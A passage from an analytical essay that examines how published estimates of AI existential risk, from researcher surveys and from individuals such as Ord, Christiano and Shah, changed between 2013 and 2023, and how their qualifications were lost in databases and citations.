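The nearest substitute is Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which two technical groups put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at about 7% on average in 2013. The mean among machine-learning researchers was 9% in 2016, after AlphaGo, and 7% in 2019, after GPT-2. Comparing these means is fairer than comparing the headline figures, and they are almost flat, although the definitions changed and the two technical groups were small.

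In 2016, 67% of the researchers surveyed said that progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10% said it had been faster in the first. Yet the dates they gave for high-level machine intelligence were later than those in earlier surveys. AI Impacts called this surprising given recent progress, but less so because the 2016 survey used a more demanding definition.

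One of the survey's questions suggests why a researcher might have admired AlphaGo without changing their forecast for HLMI. It asked about a program that could defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. According to the accompanying note, AlphaGo had played about 100 million games against itself, 2,000 times Lee's total of about 50,000. Respondents asked when the chance of such a program would reach 50% gave a median of 8.5 years, while those asked for the chance within ten years gave only 10%. Neither group thought that AlphaGo had already shown how to learn as efficiently as a person.

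The evidence on GPT-2 is better because the two surveys of machine-learning researchers came before and after its announcement in February 2019. Respondents in both surveys forecast narrower achievements as well as HLMI. Zhang and colleagues compared 18 of these and found the expected date had moved closer for 13. The date for an AI that writes a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, which they suggest may reflect recent advances in language processing based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2.

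The change in wording probably does not explain this shift. The 2016 question was when a leading laboratory could achieve each task if it tried, while the 2019 question was when someone would achieve it and make it public, which should have produced later dates. But each forecast rests on about 37 answers, and whether the changes are statistically significant depends on the test. GPT-2 also does not easily explain the largest change the paper highlights. Researchers brought forward the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, by 29 years, although GPT-2 was not known for mathematics.

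Although expectations about particular tasks changed, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed about the same, and the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's forecast for HLMI and their forecasts for narrower tasks, so researchers could apparently expect faster progress on those tasks without expecting HLMI sooner.

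Researchers also had little reason to conclude that AI in general was advancing faster than they had expected. In 2016 they expected a program to be able to win at poker by mid-2021 and at Atari video games by late 2033. Pluribus did so at poker in July 2019, and Agent57 did so at Atari games in March 2020. But the researchers' forecasts implied that about four of the listed tasks would be done by the start of 2022, and only two were. The difference could be due to chance, and some tasks may have been feasible before anyone publicly completed them.

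Ord gave the same figure for AI before and after GPT-2. Armstrong gave one estimate before AlphaGo and a lower one after GPT-2. Yudkowsky lost money betting against AlphaGo, but he had published no probability of catastrophe that he could revise. Someone else may have become more worried after seeing either system, but no published pair of estimates shows such a change.

### What long timelines did to the risk figures

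Long timelines lowered any estimate that covered only the next few decades. For example, suppose someone accepted the average HLMI forecast from 2016 and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if HLMI arrived. Their estimate for the next few decades would be below 10%, even if they expected any catastrophe to follow soon after HLMI.

| Horizon | Chance of HLMI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
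| To 2025 | 10% | 1% |
| To 2061 | 50% | 5% |
| No limit, if HLMI is certain to come eventually | 100% | 10% |

The same person would answer 1%, 5% or 10%, depending only on the period the question covers. The wording problem also applies here. The respondents who forecast full automation of labour gave it a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2138, so its probability by 2061 is between 10% and 50%. With their forecast, the middle row would be between 1% and 5%.

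An estimate that assumes HLMI will be built avoids most of this. The researchers' 5% and 2% would have been about the same whether they expected HLMI in 2040 or 2140, unless they thought the date affected the danger. A later date could reduce the danger by leaving more time for safety research. But Shah wrote that assuming human-level AI would arrive this century would make his estimate only "very slightly higher".

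Between 2016 and 2019, timelines were nearly constant, so they could not have pushed the unconditional figures far in either direction.

### How large a change could have gone unnoticed

The fall in researchers' mean from 9% in 2016 to 7% in 2019 is too small to interpret with confidence. Suppose that individual answers had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a plausible value when most are low and a few are above 50%. With 355 answers in one survey and 373 in the other, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be:

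1.96 × 15 × √(1/355 + 1/373) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The observed fall of two points is within that margin. A doubling of the mean to 18% would have been clear, so a large rise in concern among the researchers who answered these surveys is very unlikely. The calculation does not account for differences between people who answered and people who didn't.

Even a real fall in the mean could have come from new authors joining, without anyone becoming less worried. The two conferences were growing quickly, and the teams contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and 2,652 in 2019. If the original 1,634 had all still been publishing there and still averaged 9%, a mean of about 4% among the newcomers would have brought the overall mean down to 7%.

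The record for people who worked on AI safety is too thin to establish a trend. Armstrong's figures fell, Ord's stayed level and Shah's rose, and both changes could come from how the speaker framed the question or from a possibility he had left out. MIRI's researchers, who were probably the most worried group, published no series of estimates, so the figures in the tables above would be the same even if their typical estimate had risen from 50% to 80% over the period.

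## How the figures became a baseline

Most of the estimates made between 2015 and 2020 were first scattered across journal articles, podcasts and blog comments. Two projects collected them in 2020. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded the methods behind them, and Michael Aird, then at the research group Convergence Analysis, listed the numbers in a public spreadsheet. Later writers could take a starting figure from either to argue that estimates of AI risk had risen or fallen.

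### Grading the methods

Some researchers estimate existential risk from general principles. The doomsday argument, for example, infers how long humanity will last from where people alive today stand in its history. Others build models from the frequency of past events or from the steps that would lead to a disaster. Many rely on one person's opinion or the average opinion of a group. A few question experts in a structured way that should improve their answers.

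Beard and colleagues informally graded these methods from Very Low to High on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and utility is how much its results help people choose policies or explain a risk. The other two criteria are how well a method handles uncertainty and whether a small research group could apply it. The table shows their grades for six methods, with examples from 2015 to 2020.

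| Method | Example for AI or extinction | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Baum and colleagues' 25% | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| One person's judgement | Ord's 1 in 10 | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Average of experts' answers | Machine-learning researchers' 5% | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction market | Metaculus users' 1% | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
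| Structured questioning of experts | Pamlin and Armstrong's 0–10%, in part | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian network | None | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |

Ord's book came out after the review, so the grade applies to his method, not his estimate. Beard and colleagues did discuss Metaculus as a prediction market, although strictly it is not one.

No method proved best. In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws the possible causes of a disaster and specifies how each depends on the others. This could account for careless developers failing at both containment and safe goals, a link that is ignored when the separate probabilities are simply multiplied. But building a network takes a lot of skill and information, and nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly.

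Of all the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on opinion. Every source on AI did, including the fault tree. The usual method for AI was to average survey responses. Beard and colleagues thought most of these surveys were conducted with little concern for the diversity of participants, the statistics or the uncertainty of the results, but they made an exception for the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

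They also warned against combining medians. Suppose three people put the chance that superintelligence arrives at 90%, 50% and 20%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 2%, 50% and 60%. Both medians are 50%, and their product is 25%. But the three people's overall estimates are 1.8%, 25% and 12%, with a median of 12%. A later author who multiplied published medians to get an unconditional baseline could therefore be wrong by a factor of two without misreading any source.

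Beard and colleagues recommended questioning experts on AI in a more structured way. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions in two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. Experts who gave extreme answers have to justify them, and everyone can revise their answers. In the newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts defend their estimates to one another and then submit final figures anonymously, without having to agree.

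AI researchers who entered 0% or 5% in an online form in 2016 had no interviewer to question their answers. David Manheim's unpublished interviews with specialists in infectious disease show how such questioning can change people's answers. The specialists tended to dispute that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could have catastrophic effects and challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not. He then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Afterward, only one still called it impossible, and that person now had a reason, which was the belief that public health measures would always be sufficient.

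Structured methods have faults too. Participants may shift towards the group's view to avoid an argument, or split into opposing camps. The organisers still choose the experts, and discussion can't supply missing evidence. For AI, the main benefit would have been a record of reasons, which later researchers could have used to check which reason had changed when an estimate changed.

Without such a record, even asking the same people again may not show whether their estimates are reliable. Researchers who study sea levels once asked experts for the same estimate twice, two years apart, without letting them look up their first answers. Beard and colleagues point out that an expert whose answer changes may have been guessing both times, or may have learned something in between.

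They also generally assumed that risk assessments describe business as usual. Ord's one in ten does not, because he had already assumed a stronger response. A reader who missed this and compared his figure with a later business-as-usual estimate could wrongly conclude that the estimated risk had risen.

### Aird's database

Aird (2020) announced his *Database of existential risk estimates* on 15 April 2020, six weeks after *The Precipice* appeared. He created it partly because figures from the 2008 Oxford survey were still circulating. He bet that most of his readers had seen them, and he believed they had played a part in his own change of career. Yet the survey was informal and twelve years old, and Aird noted that Beard and colleagues' appendix lists only 13 participants. If all 13 answered, the much-repeated 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI is the seventh-highest answer.

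Aird expected people to treat Ord's estimates in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years. People who know only one number tend to anchor on it, starting from it and adjusting too little. They may also adopt a figure because others have, which economists call an information cascade. He hoped that a wide range of numbers would influence readers in different directions, so that the effects would partly cancel out. He also linked to a blank version of the spreadsheet first, so that readers could write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's.

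On the front sheet, Aird warns that the estimates are "unlikely to be very independent". This matters a lot for anyone who averages them. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In May 2020, the main sheet had nine entries for AI. If the correlation between them were 0.5, they would carry as much information as 1.8 independent estimates (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5)). Correlation can also exaggerate a trend, because several people may raise their figures after one respected person does.

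Aird also set out the case against relying on such numbers. Many estimates are quick guesses, and it is often hard to tell what the person was estimating. People who publish estimates are usually more worried than average. Experts often forecast badly even a few years ahead.

Aird answered that people were already making decisions about careers and research, and that rough numbers were probably much better for this purpose than words such as "plausible". One reader suggested adding a prediction by the physicist Frank Tipler that gave no probability. Aird included the quotation but left the estimate blank, because someone who says something will happen may mean that the chance is above 50%, or only that it deserves more attention.

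Another reader worried about how people would react to unconditional estimates. If Alice tells Bob there is a 5% chance that everyone will die from X, and her figure already includes whatever people will do about it, Bob may dismiss her as a crackpot or conclude that he can do nothing. He might think harder about a 10% chance "if humanity won't take X seriously". Aird replied that this figure is also incomplete, because the chance might still be 10% if humanity did take X seriously. Alice would do best to give the chance in both cases, since the difference is the risk that Bob could help to reduce.

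Other people soon used the database. A commenter was consulting it for a report on existential risks for a think tank at the Estonian parliament. *Some additional thoughts on existential and extinction risk*, part of a project on how much philanthropists should discount the future, cites Aird for the point that estimates of extinction are extremely rough. CSER recommends the database to researchers but advises them not to repeat the estimates blindly as facts. It also urges particular caution in public, because less careful writers can sensationalise even responsible coverage.

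The strongest argument for the database is that it showed how widely estimates differed. A reader who saw Ord's 10% next to Fodor's 0.05% was less likely to treat either as established. But a spreadsheet also separates a number from the conversation in which someone gave it. Aird later thought he should have discussed this "hedge drift", the tendency of a claim to lose its qualifications as people repeat it. He conceded that his database drew more attention to the numbers than to their exact wording and context.

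### How the qualifications fell away

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published in June 2020, Critch and Krueger used the 2016 survey to argue for technical research on preventing human extinction. They quoted its results at length, including the 5% median for an "extremely bad" outcome, and kept the words "median" and "e.g., human extinction". But they described it as a survey of "the 1634 researchers" who had published at one conference, NIPS, which implies nearly five times as many respondents as there were. Grace and colleagues had contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 had responded.

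Critch and Krueger also wrote of a consensus that HLMI would most likely arrive this century, and left out the much later forecasts for full automation of labour. These slips do little damage to their argument, which needs only enough uncertainty to justify "some immediate research attention", and they said they were not trying to show that catastrophe was likely. The slips matter more to someone who uses the 5% from their report as a baseline for measuring change.

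Even people who worked to prevent such errors made some. Beard and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Fergus Simpson for a 20% probability that humanity will not survive the next century. Aird found that Simpson had written of a "global catastrophic risk" of 0.2% a year, and a global catastrophe need not mean extinction.

Aird's own spreadsheet had problems as well. He meant its main sheet mostly for unconditional estimates, but the May 2020 version includes the researchers' 5%, which was conditional on HLMI existing. Müller and Bostrom's 18%, which has the same condition, isn't on that sheet. Aird also gives Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for an infinite impact from synthetic biology as 0.0001%, but their report has 0.01%. The smaller number is their estimate for a global pandemic, so someone probably copied it from the wrong row.

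The largest errors came when software needed a single number for every entry. Metaforecast is a site for searching forecasts collected from many platforms. One of its data files contains entries from Aird's database, each with a description and one machine-readable probability.

| Source of the estimate | Original figure | Probability in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 0.1–1% | 5.5% |
| Christiano | About 10%, as an expected loss | 1% |
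| Pamlin and Armstrong | 0–10% | 5% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 5–30% | 17.5% |
| Metaculus, extinction from any cause | Median 1%, mean 8% | 8% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 33–50% | 4,150% |

The midpoint of Garfinkel's range is 0.55%, so the file's figure for him has a misplaced decimal point. Its figure for Christiano is too low by a factor of ten. The file therefore makes Garfinkel look more than five times as worried as Christiano, although his highest estimate was a tenth of Christiano's. The error in Tallinn's entry is easier to notice because the figure is impossible, and the file also gives a probability of minus 4,050% that the catastrophe will not happen.

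The midpoints for Pamlin and Armstrong and for Armstrong are calculated correctly, but they may mislead more people because they look reasonable. Pamlin and Armstrong had chosen not to give a single figure. A careful reader could recover the original figures from the descriptions, but a program that read only the probabilities would miss them.

Averaging the estimates removes even more context. One copy of Aird's database has extra columns, apparently added by a user, that convert eight estimates of "total risk" into a chance per century and give their mean as 18.2% and their median as 17.6%. Both are close to Ord's one in six, but they are weak support for it because the estimates cover different outcomes. Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, the Oxford participants were estimating the chance of extinction, and the astronomer Martin Rees was estimating the chance that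 present civilisation will not survive the century, which he put at about even. Without Rees's estimate, the mean drops to 13.5%.

The conversion also assumes that the risk is the same every year, so the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least 30% over five centuries becomes 6.9% for one century. This average illustrates why CSER advises against combining estimates without reviewing how they might interact.

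### The researchers' 5%, measured again

The surveys of machine-learning researchers offer the best comparison with later years, because the teams kept the main question almost unchanged. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023. Respondents saw the same five outcomes and the same definition of HLMI as in 2016, so the event and the condition match, and the question again had no time limit.

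| "Extremely bad" outcome, given HLMI | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 355 | 373 | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 9% | 7% | 14% | 9% |

In 2023 the team wrote to authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The 2019 survey differs from the others because another team ran it and most respondents saw a definition of HLMI that was easier to meet.

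The median and the mean were the same in 2023 as in 2016, but both moved in between, so an author could show a rise or a fall by choosing the years. The mean doubled from 2019 to 2022, then fell by more than a third from 2022 to 2023. The median more than doubled from 2019 to 2023. The comparison stops before the fourth survey, which ran in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026.

The changes in the mean are too large to be sampling error alone. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.7 points for the change from 2016 to 2022 and 1.8 points for the change from 2022 to 2023. Both changes were five points. Since the median stayed the same, the difference was mostly among people with higher estimates. The share who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

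The later surveys added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". No respondent saw more than one of these questions.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
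| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to the question asked in both 2016 and 2022 was 5% each time. The 10% in the middle row comes from a question that was not asked in 2016, so it is the figure most likely to mislead readers into thinking that researchers' estimates had doubled. The new questions also do not tell people to assume that HLMI will exist.

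The middle row is also hard to reconcile with the first. If people lose control of advanced AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so the probability in the first row should be at least as high as the one in the middle row. Respondents instead gave the middle row the higher probability. In 2023 the means differed by about three points, with a margin of error of 2.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong seems to have raised respondents' estimates. The difference in medians, 5% compared with 10%, is larger than any change in the old question's median between 2016 and 2023.

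The question with a 100-year limit is the closest match to Ord's one in ten. It is unconditional, covers the same length of time and includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction. His 10% lies between the median answer of 5% and the mean of 14.4%. However, the question covers every way AI advances could cause these outcomes, while Ord's estimate is for unaligned AI. No survey before 2020 included the question, so the results can't show whether researchers moved towards his view or away from it.

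The wording varies even within the paper on the 2023 survey. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that up to 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, while elsewhere they write "at least" 10%. "At least" must be correct, because the 51.4% comes from a question whose median answer was 10%. If more than half of its respondents had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. Because 10% is such a common answer, the share who answered above it could be much smaller than 51.4%.

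Researchers' views on what to do changed far more than their probabilities. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Some respondents in 2023 saw a definition of safety research with an extra example about bias, but their answers did not differ significantly from the others'. The share who ranked Russell's problem of machines with the wrong objectives among the most important in the field rose from 5% to 13%. Concern, in the sense of wanting something done, grew substantially over those seven years, while the median probability of disaster stayed at 5%.

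Expectations about timing also changed, which affects any unconditional estimate. In the 2016 survey, respondents on average gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Someone who put the risk of disaster given HLMI at 9% throughout, and expected any disaster to come soon after HLMI, would have estimated the overall risk at 4.5% by 2061 using the first forecast and by 2047 using the last.

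The size of that shift also depends on the wording. The forecast date for the automation of all occupations was 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 26 years later, while the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier. In 2023, people who answered with a year gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, and the answers of people who gave probabilities implied 34 years. Both are shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the move towards earlier dates in 2023 was probably real.

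### People who restated their figures

Paul Christiano's figures from 2019 and 2021 are closely comparable because both are expected losses from failure to align AI, with no time limit. His estimate was about 10% in 2019 and 10 or 20% in 2021, so it may have stayed the same or as much as doubled.

80,000 Hours gave a range of 1 to 10% in 2017 and "something like 10%" in the later revision. That is a tenfold rise from the bottom of the range but no change from the top. It is nearly double the midpoint of 5.5%, but 80,000 Hours never said that 5.5% was its best guess. It is also unclear whether a later figure for existential catastrophe refers to the same event, because the 2017 profile's term, "serious catastrophe", is vague.

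Some of Rohin Shah's figures assume no further work by longtermists and others assume their help, so they are easy to compare wrongly. A reader who compared the 10% from 2019 with the 9% from 2020 would report a slight fall, when his estimates had risen under both assumptions. Aird noted the revision to 9% in the May 2020 version of his database but left 5% in the estimate column. Anyone who used only that column as a baseline would be using a figure Shah had already replaced.

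Ord's one in ten is a better baseline than most, because he explained what counts as a catastrophe, that the figure is unconditional and that it covers 100 years. But those years run from 2020 to 2120, while many forecasters use 2100 as their deadline. Suppose someone agreed with Ord in 2020, spread the risk evenly over the century and never changed their mind. Asked in 2026 about the 74 years to 2100, they would answer:

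1 − 0.9^(74/100) ≈ 7.5%

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% over the next hundred years. Someone who accepts that figure and spreads the danger evenly over the century would give about 7.5% for the first 75 years, which looks like a fall of a quarter. If they instead expected nearly all the danger to come by 2060, their answer would still be close to 10%. A reader comparing a new estimate with Ord's therefore needs to know both when the forecast ends and when its author expects the danger to come.
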